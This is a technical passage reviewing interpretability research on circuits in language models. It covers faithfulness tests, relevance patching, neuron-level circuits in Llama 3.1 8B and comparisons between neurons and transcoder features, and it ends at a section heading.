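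Different circuits can get a perfect score on the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask that switches GPT-2's edges on or off, and added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. On the indirect-object task, this gave two subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the total, that shared only 96 edges. With every edge outside it set to zero, each subgraph still ranked the right name above the wrong one 100% of the time. They also found a three-edge subgraph that does the task, and when they excluded any one of its edges, they could still find other good subgraphs.

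They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms in the model. It may also be that training a mask assembles a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

 

Conmy and colleagues found that an earlier mask-learning method, when used with zero ablation, could also improve its score on control networks whose weights they had reset. Chen and colleagues found that deleting the smaller subgraph from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names. Yet the remaining model still had 1,193 of the other subgraph's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 edges that the two subgraphs share are essential, or the other subgraph only works when most of the model is switched off.

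### Parts that cancel out

A faithfulness test usually ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which makes it weaker than it looks. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", head B subtracts 3 from it, and the rest of the model produces a logit difference of 4. If ablating a head sets its contribution to zero, the results are:

| Ablated heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
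| A and B | 4 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 7 |

A circuit that omits both heads has a faithfulness of 1, even though changing only one of them would change the output substantially. Information flow routes can have the same problem. If two large vectors cancel and a small one remains, the formula gives both large ones an importance of zero.

A stricter test would require the output to stay about the same whichever subset of the parts outside the graph we ablate. We can't check every subset, since 100 parts have about 10³⁰ of them, but we can search for the one whose ablation changes the output most. One method for splitting weight matrices, covered later, trains against such ablations.

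GPT-2 small has heads that work against each other in this way. The negative name mover heads attend to the same names as the name movers but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit without the negative heads or the backup name movers. It scored better on faithfulness than their full circuit, which includes both groups, even though it was less complete. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46.

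To deal with this, they used a stricter version of completeness than the one defined earlier. For any set K of heads in the circuit, ablating K should have the same effect on the circuit as on the model. With F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit and M for the model, the error is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

This test can reveal a redundant mechanism that the circuit omits. If a model has two identical mechanisms and the circuit contains only one, ablating that one destroys the circuit but leaves the model working. For the full circuit, the error was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When Wang and colleagues searched for the K that gave the largest error, it rose to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The test would still miss heads A and B, because it never ablates one without the other.

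### Necessity

Ablating enough of a model will damage almost any behaviour, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose statistical tests against random circuits, where the null hypothesis might be that 90% of random circuits are more faithful than the candidate. Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set of outside parts that has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers:

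necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If accuracy falls from 100% to 80% without the random set and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6.

Redundancy can make important parts look unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, causes this redundancy. Because of it, they had to ablate other heads first, usually those of the same class, to show that each head in their circuit contributes something. Every head then met a low threshold, changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

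### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani's study, which found that inputs share heads and MLP layers but few neurons, tests the other two claims most directly. Its six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of a science exam. Its five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new inputs.

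The specificity test compares the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit with the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. With heads and MLP layers as nodes and EAP-IG as the scoring method, the gap was 0.7 percentage points. Ablating the circuit for science questions lowered accuracy on addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition did. With neurons as nodes, the gap was 29.4 points. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the two gaps were 1.6 and 36.1 points.

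The gap is near zero partly because of the cut-off, which keeps only the top 10% of nodes. In Gemma 2 2B that is 24 nodes, and the model has 26 MLP layers. MLP layers score high on every task, so the average circuit for an addition problem contained 23.7 MLP layers and 0.3 heads, and circuits like these are bound to overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 nodes appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. So the result is stronger evidence about MLP layers than about heads.

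But using attention heads doesn't seem to make circuits task-specific either. A second scoring method, relevance patching, selected more heads in the Gemma models, but the gap across all models was still only 5.4 points. Li and Subramani also ablated only the nodes that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive nodes removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

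The circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit), while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

For Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the experiments with SAE features from the residual stream:

| Unit | Average share of an input's circuit that the task circuit covers | Specificity gap, as % of original accuracy |
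|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Features were a little more consistent than neurons, but most of the difference came from addition. Feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, which kept 10% of all neurons but only 10% of the features whose activation differed between the paired inputs. Ablation also left the SAEs' errors untouched, so any information in them survived.

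On the indirect-object task, a task-level graph of small units can miss features that matter for individual inputs. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across inputs left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each input's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. The recurring features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence.

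So neither size of unit gave circuits that were both consistent and specific, and SAE features didn't solve the problem. It's unclear whether this holds for larger models or for tasks with longer answers.

### One circuit per task?

Most methods average their scores over a dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

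| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the two separate tasks don't work on each other's examples, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Only 2% of the mixture circuit's edges were in neither of the separate circuits, so it looks like a union of two mechanisms, although you can't tell that from its faithfulness score.

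A circuit that is faithful on one variant of a task may not be faithful on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words, and checked whether the circuit for one variant was faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

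Any shortfall larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, so some of these failures may be minor. Circuits that failed to transfer in either direction still shared many edges, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for circuits that transferred both ways. The 7 pairs, a small minority, are the best evidence for distinct mechanisms within a task.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. They represent each example by the edges that account for 99% of its attribution, compress this to 20 numbers, cluster the examples and find a circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, this produced seven clusters, each with examples from only one task. The results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants, and for four of those pairs the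 clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to investigate. Other researchers trace a separate circuit for every prompt from its attention, as a later section describes.

### What whole heads leave unexplained

An edge between two heads shows that one influences the other, but not what information passes between them. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to find out whether the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the name "John" or the position where "John" first appears. When they replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position information was different, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the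 name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

A bigger gap is that a graph of heads doesn't show what the MLP layers do. Wang and colleagues left all of these layers intact when they tested their circuit. GPT-2 small could still do the task when they ablated any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they ablated all the later ones together, so the task does depend on them. Making each layer a node doesn't help much, because a node that stands for thousands of neurons turns up in the circuit for almost every task. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

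Researchers still use these graphs because they are small and take little compute. They don't require training a second network, and they have no error nodes because the outputs of the heads and MLP layers add up exactly to the residual stream. Attention weights also show directly which words a head reads from.

Researchers can also use such a graph to predict mistakes. The indirect-object circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence in the middle of the prompt that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John", the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

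## Single neurons as nodes

A graph whose nodes are whole MLP layers can't show what happens inside those layers. The obvious way to divide a layer is into neurons, but most circuit researchers have avoided this because they expected neurons to be uninterpretable and neuron circuits to be huge. Marks and colleagues seemed to confirm these expectations when they found that neuron circuits needed many times more nodes than feature circuits.

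Arora and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, argue that neurons did badly in the experiments because of which vector's coordinates people counted as neurons and how they scored them. After changing both, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that were about as small as circuits of SAE features.

### Activations or outputs

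Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B takes a vector of 4,096 coordinates from the residual stream, computes 14,336 neuron activations and maps them back to 4,096 coordinates with its output matrix. Either the neuron activations or the output coordinates can serve as nodes in the graph. Marks and colleagues used the output coordinates.

MLP activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. The MLP output has no privileged basis, since each neuron writes along its own direction, usually with some component along every coordinate, and later layers apply matrices that can pick out any direction equally well.

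For example, a neuron with activation 10 and output direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) adds 5 to each of four output coordinates. A circuit can include this contribution with one node if the nodes are activations, but needs four if they are output coordinates, and those four also include what the other neurons write to the same coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron's contribution can spread over thousands of coordinates.

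### Integrated gradients

Choosing neurons for a circuit requires a score for each neuron. Let x be a prompt such as "The parents", x′ a contrasting prompt such as "The parent", and m the logit of the right verb for x minus the logit of the wrong one. The score that takes the least compute is the gradient estimate described earlier, the change in activation times the gradient of m, but a gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

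Suppose m rises by 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant at higher activations. If the activation is 0 on x′ and 4 on x, the neuron accounts for a change of 1 in m. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so the gradient-based score is also zero.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the whole way from one value to the other. With v(x) for the neuron's activation on x and Δv = v(x) − v(x′),

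IG score = Δv × average of ∂m/∂v over the values v(x′) + α·Δv, for α from 0 to 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 for the rest, so the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is correct. In practice, the gradient is averaged over a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4), only the first two have a gradient of 1, so the score is 0.8. Each point also requires its own backward pass through the model. Marks and colleagues used ten points, as did Arora and colleagues when they tested IG.

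### Relevance patching

The alternative still uses a single backward pass but changes what it computes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) takes its rules for this pass from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output score backward and divides it among the inputs at every step. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at the same time and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons and the edges between them.

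RelP (short for relevance patching) replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that has the same output on the current prompt. It does this by treating part of the operation as a constant:

| Operation | What the model computes | Constant in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the stream | x / √(ε + mean of x²) | the denominator |
| Swish function in the gate | z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | σ(z) |
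| Attention | Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (value vector at j) | the attention weights aᵢⱼ |

The score of a neuron is then

RelP score = Δv × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in this replacement model

If there is no contrasting prompt, v(x) takes the place of Δv in both scores, which amounts to comparing the neuron with zero.

The rules are meant to make the contributions of a layer's inputs add up to its output. Ordinary gradients violate this. For example, doubling the residual stream leaves the rescaled stream almost unchanged, so multiplying each coordinate by its gradient and adding up the products gives a sum close to zero. Holding the denominator constant makes the sum equal the actual output.

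Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the scores against real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. RelP generally tracked the true effects better than ordinary gradients did. The improvement was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

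For units as large as heads and MLP layers, ordinary gradients may be good enough. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on a public benchmark for finding circuits of these units. The benchmark measures how far a method's circuits are from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes. On five tasks in Llama 3.1, the average error was 0.08 for both RelP and edge attribution patching with ordinary gradients, and 0.10 for the variant that averages gradients.

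### Gated neurons and the half rule

Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two readings of the stream. Take a neuron whose gate input is 2 and whose other, linear input is 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.8808, its activation is

0.8808 × 2 × 3 ≈ 5.28

With 0.8808 held constant, the gradient for the gate input is 0.8808 × 3 ≈ 2.64, and multiplying this by the input of 2 gives 5.28. The gradient for the linear input is 0.8808 × 2 ≈ 1.76, and multiplying this by the input of 3 also gives 5.28. Together the two paths receive 10.57, twice the neuron's output. The half rule halves the gradient at the multiplication, so each path receives 2.64.

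Arora and colleagues prove that the factor is always exactly two. With σ held constant, doubling the stream doubles both inputs and quadruples the activation. By Euler's homogeneous function theorem, when a function scales this way, the sum of each input times its gradient is twice the function's value. Without the half rule, a path's score would double at every gated layer it passes through, making it 32 times too large after five layers.

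The equal split is a convention, however. Setting either input to zero would remove the entire 5.28, so there is no fact about which one contributed more. Because σ is held constant, the graph also doesn't show what raised it to 0.88. With a gate input slightly above zero, σ would have been about 0.5.

### Edges

The same approach gives a weight for the edge from a source neuron s to a later target neuron t, with the target's activation in place of m:

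IG edge = vₛ × average of ∂vₜ/∂vₛ over the values α·vₛ, for α from 0 to 1

RelP edge = vₛ × ∂vₜ/∂vₛ in the replacement model

These weights are in units of the target's activation, which makes them hard to compare across targets. Arora and colleagues therefore convert them into what they call attribution flow:

flow from s to t = (edge from s to t / vₜ) × score of t

If the target has an activation of 6 and the source contributes 1.5 of it, the edge gets a quarter of the target's score. If that score is 2, the flow is 0.5. Gated neurons can also have negative activations. A source that contributes −1.5 to an activation of −6 should get the same credit, and it does because its contribution is divided by the activation.

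An edge weight should also count only the source's direct effect on the target. Suppose neuron C has an activation of 3, of which 1 comes directly from neuron A and 2 from neuron B, and B is active only because of A. An ordinary backward pass from C to A follows both routes, so the edge from A to C gets a weight of 3. The edge from B to C gets 2, so C's incoming edges add up to 5. The extra 2 is A's influence through B, which the graph already shows as a path from A to B to C.

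To prevent this, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP layer between the source and the target, so that the neurons in those layers count as constants. The edge from A to C then has a weight of 1, and the incoming edges add up to 3. Node scores don't need these stops because they are meant to include a neuron's effect on the output through every route.

An edge can still pass through attention heads, because the heads are linear when their attention weights are held constant. A neuron at the word "Texas" can therefore have an edge to a neuron at the last position. But the graph doesn't show which head carried the information or why the head attended to that word. Transcoder graphs with frozen attention have the same limitation.

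### The subject-verb agreement test

Arora and colleagues reused the benchmark of Marks and colleagues, in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The four tasks differ in what comes between the subject and the verb. In the simplest, "The parents" should be followed by "are". In the hardest, another noun comes before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have".

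For each task, they scored every node on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the k nodes with the highest scores and replaced the others with their averages. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They did this for several kinds of node: MLP activations, coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and features from a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs' error terms could also join the circuit if they scored high enough, which favoured the SAEs because each error term is a whole vector.

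With IG scores, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations to choose from. They were still somewhat larger than circuits built from SAE features, but using RelP eliminated this difference. About 200 of the model's 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also slightly improved the results for SAEs on MLP outputs, but not for SAEs on the residual stream.

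The choice of coordinates seems to have mattered more than the scoring method. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried RelP on Pythia-70M in the original set-up of Marks and colleagues, neurons still did about as badly against features as before. But Pythia-70M is very small and has no gated neurons, so the two experiments differ in more than the coordinates.

The result for MLP activations held in several other setups. When Arora and colleagues scored neurons without contrasting prompts, activations gave the smallest circuits of all the units they tried, under both mean and zero ablation. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of activations were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs (about 100 times smaller in the 2B model) and nearly as small as circuits of SAE features. Using SAEs with four times as many features made little difference in the 2B model.

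Arora and colleagues also suggest why activations do better. Activation scores are more spread out than those of other coordinates, with more extreme values, so a few top neurons account for more of the total. These top neurons come from all depths of the model, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs are almost all in the last two layers. They speculate that modern architectures favour this kind of sparsity, because gated layers may fit in more features without making neurons less selective, and mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their neurons on each token.

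Some of the neurons in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" are clearly related to grammar. At the subject and the word after it, the circuit mostly contains neurons from the middle layers that represent whether a noun is singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word, neurons in very late layers represent the form of the upcoming verb, and one in layer 29 is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

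Other neurons are harder to summarise. A neuron in layer 30 has positive activations at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative ones on plural verbs and nouns in German and Ukrainian. Both have something to do with plurals, but guessing this from either kind of text alone would take some effort.

Subject-verb agreement is an easy test for methods that look for small circuits, because only one piece of information matters, there are two answers to compare, and all the sentences in a task share a template. More varied tasks may not have a small set of neurons that works for every prompt. In Li and Subramani's experiments on six other tasks, the neurons that recurred across inputs made up only a few per cent of a typical input's circuit. The agreement test also compared neurons only with SAE features. The next section covers later work that compares them with transcoder features.

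### Testing the edges

Arora and colleagues tested the edges separately, because a set of neurons can score well even if the edges between them are wrong. They started from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, calculated the flow between every pair and kept the edges with the largest flows. RelP with stopped gradients did best, with a faithfulness of over 80%. RelP without the stops and IG came next, though their order is unclear.

 

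The paper reports that this took about 100,000 edges, or 10% of the candidates, but those figures are inconsistent. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, which agrees with the paper's figure of up to 500,000 candidate edges, and 100,000 edges would be 20% of them. Either the share was 20% or the number of edges was closer to 50,000.

In both cases, the graph is dense. The average neuron has 50 incoming edges when the graph has 50,000 edges, and 100 when it has 100,000. A graph of 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 edges. So a few hundred neurons may be enough to reproduce the behaviour, but there is no evidence yet that a similarly small number of connections would be.

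It's also unclear how directly this experiment tests the connections. The paper's ablation formula replaces neurons' values, and a neuron leaves the circuit once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. If the edge test follows that formula, a connection missing from the graph stays active as long as the neurons at both ends remain in the circuit.

### The Dallas prompt with neurons

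Arora and colleagues then repeated the best-known example from the work on transcoder graphs. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and had its reply start with "Answer:". They set m to the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum, which left 257 neurons.

To find out what these neurons respond to, they used the automatically written descriptions of every neuron in this model that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had published in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and the one chosen was the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations. Positive and negative activations have separate descriptions.

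Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4, where 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the neurons off and negative numbers reverse them:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to | Did steering change the top answer? |
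|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | (descriptions not listed) | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | text about capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" | Yes |

Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model answer with the capital of a different state, as one would expect if it first works out the state and then looks up its capital. The Haiku experiment was stronger because Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside the model and got "Sacramento". Scaling neurons that are already active can remove Texas but can't replace it with a chosen state.

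The "state" group may have failed because other neurons carry the same information, or because the group does not do what its label suggests. The labels are fairly loose in general. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas.

The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is in layer 23, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same form about different cities. Changing this one neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") on most of the questions.

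One neuron out of 459,000 can have a large and understandable effect that holds across many prompts. Arora and colleagues take this effect as evidence that the model maps states to their capitals in a separate internal step, which is consistent with the model falling back on the state. But the neuron may only make the model answer with a capital, while other neurons retrieve the specific one.

The match with Haiku is less impressive than it looks because the researchers selected the neurons by hand. They knew which six groups they were looking for and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. They also showed each group's effect at only one steering strength, which they chose. They tested the graph only by steering, so there is no faithfulness score for either the 257 neurons or the 23. Still, steering had real effects in the original model, and these are better evidence than the resemblance between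 the two graphs.

### Finding neurons with labelled examples

Addition problems reveal another weakness of relying on descriptions. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a neuron scores higher on a random sum with a given property than on one without it. A value of 0.5 means no relation, and values near 0 or 1 mean a strong one.

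For every digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron had an AUROC of 0.9 or more for sums ending in that digit. The best neuron for sums ending in 2 reached 0.998. It accounted for 3.7% of the output on those sums and almost none on the others. As a check, the search was repeated for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the search does not find a pattern for every divisor.

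Most of these neurons' descriptions don't mention last digits. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years in texts on US presidents and history, although its examples end in 7. Someone who chose neurons by their descriptions would probably miss this neuron. Choosing neurons with labelled examples solves that problem, but only if the researcher already has an idea of what the model might be computing.

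A test with antonyms was less conclusive. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for the language of the prompt, for concepts such as "hot" and for attributes such as temperature, but no single neuron for the idea of an opposite. The model must somehow represent that the prompt asks for an opposite, so it may use different neurons for different words, or many neurons that are each weakly related to the idea.

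A neuron's description can also mislead because it mostly reflects the texts on which the neuron is most active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable over the full range of activations.

### Excluded neurons and graph size

Arora and colleagues manually excluded twelve neurons, each in a different layer, from the graphs. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers concluded that they are always active and carry no useful information about the task.

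This may be true, but seven of them also appear in the results of another experiment, where the model had to infer a user's gender from a short self-description. On the examples with non-binary users, each of the seven accounted for between 2.9% and 9.7% of the output, and several were among the highest-scoring neurons listed. (The shares overlap because one path can run through several neurons.) Their scores also differed systematically between these examples and the rest, with AUROCs between 0.005 and 0.14. A neuron that is always active can still affect the output differently from prompt to prompt, depending on what later layers do with its activation.

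Their high scores may come partly from the choice of m. A neuron that raises all five of the top logits equally gets a high score, although it doesn't raise "Austin" relative to the other four. Using the difference between two logits as m, as in the agreement test, would cancel out this equal effect. It would also require choosing a wrong answer to compare with, which is easy for verbs and harder for open questions.

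Even without the twelve, the graphs are too large to read. The graph for the nine-word question about Dallas has 257 neurons and up to 32,896 edges between them. Arora and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their method and call for ways to group neurons and describe the groups automatically. They have since built tools to do this.

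## How single neurons compare with transcoder features

Neurons did about as well as SAE features on subject-verb agreement, but the best-known attribution graphs use transcoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built graphs of the same model from neurons and from transcoder features. They noticed that many transcoder features had a counterpart neuron with similar connections and effects on the logits. They then examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see how common these counterparts are and what the features without one contribute.

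### Turning neurons into features

Unlike a transcoder feature, a gated neuron reads two directions, w and v, and can have a negative activation. To make neurons comparable with transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron into two features, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones.

Each half has roughly one encoder direction. Write g = x · w and u = x · v. When g is large, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is about g × u. Its gradient with respect to the input x is

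u·w + g·v

If g and u are about equal, the gradient points along w + v. If u is about −g, the activation is negative, and its size grows fastest along w − v. These two directions are the neuron's effective encoders. The neuron writes along its output direction in both cases, but with opposite signs. The approximation only works for strong activations where g and u have similar sizes. In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at strong activations roughly matched the prediction.

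The second step is to keep only the k neurons with the largest absolute activations at each token, with k usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. The MLP layer then has the same form as a narrow transcoder. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 half-neurons. The transcoders for this model in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, have 262,144 features per layer.

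### Neuron features

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature that closely matches a single neuron. Its encoder must have a cosine similarity above a threshold with one of the neuron's effective encoders, and its decoder must meet the same threshold with that neuron's output direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski use a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster.

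Neuron features are a small part of the dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. At a threshold of 0.7, they made up between 14% and 59% of all active features in the second half of the layers, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. For 11 of the 13, the share was lower in the first half of the layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features accounted for at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for eight of nine transcoders.

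A neuron's activation is also a good predictor of when its neuron feature is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so a typical neuron feature is a more selective version of its neuron.

Most features in a transcoder dictionary don't correspond to a neuron, but a large share of the ones active at any moment in late layers do. An earlier paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), compared the decoders of 16,384 transcoder features with the neurons of one layer in Gemma 2 2B. For 66% of the features, the best match had a similarity below 0.3, and only 3.2% had a match above 0.9. These percentages seem to conflict with the large share of matches among active features, but they count every feature once, however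 rarely it was active.

### Output divergence and reconstruction error

Reconstruction error and output divergence are two common measures of how well a set of units can replace the MLP layers. Reconstruction error is the squared error in a layer's output divided by the output's variance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Output divergence is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the replacement model's.

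Ameisen and colleagues found that thresholded neurons made a worse replacement for the MLP layers than transcoders did. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the top-k neurons gave a high divergence and a reconstruction error above 1.

They then trained a linear map for each layer that corrects the output of the remaining neurons. This brought the neurons' output divergence below that of the transcoders across models, but the neurons' reconstruction error remained substantially higher. The correction doesn't make the graph harder to build, because a linear map gives each neuron a new output direction.

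Adding a second linear map, straight from the layer's input to its output, reduced the neurons' reconstruction error below the transcoders' but didn't improve the divergence. This map also carries information that bypasses the neurons and that a graph of neurons would therefore not explain.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. They may be right, but their comparison favours neurons. They trained the linear maps partly to reduce output divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same correction.

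### Replacement scores

The replacement score of an attribution graph is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. A graph that includes every neuron scores 1, and dropping neurons lowers the score.

On 30 prompts, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when between 10 and 100 units were active per token, which is the practical range for graphs, but the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves did not. A good transcoder can therefore explain more than neurons with the same number of nodes, perhaps because one feature can replace several neurons.

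Neuron graphs can still be useful at this size. Gemma 3 27B starts to write distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski extracted a vector that makes the model write this way, traced its effects through a neuron graph and had a language model pick out the neurons related to emotion, which left 41. Multiplying the output of these neurons by −4 reduced the share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 from 66% to 31%. Gemma's scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

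### Finding a given concept

Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to recognise a concept. For each concept, the researcher picks the k units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it, then trains a simple classifier on those units' activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on 113 tasks, such as recognising sentiment, toxicity or a programming language. Neurons matched or beat transcoder features on every model. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.849 for the best single feature. Neurons did better on 70 tasks and features on 18, with 25 ties.

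This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifier can succeed by using units that only correlate with the concept. On a similar test, Ye and colleagues found that the neurons of a network with random weights scored 0.798. In the trained Gemma 2 2B, the ten most active neurons at each token scored 0.768, all neurons together scored 0.827, and transcoder features scored 0.854.

The tasks where transcoders consistently did better involved bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 bigrams in the first six layers, using texts with only one of the two words as negative examples. Eight neurons together detected the bigrams almost perfectly in Gemma 3 4B, with an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But the text that most strongly activated the best single unit contained the right bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features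 and 0.0% of the neurons.

So the neurons carry the information together, while the transcoder has a separate feature for it. How often this happens depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes, 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. Transcoders may be less necessary for this in mixture-of-experts models, because those models have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, the rate for routed-expert neurons was 20.1%.

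### Strongest activations and the full range

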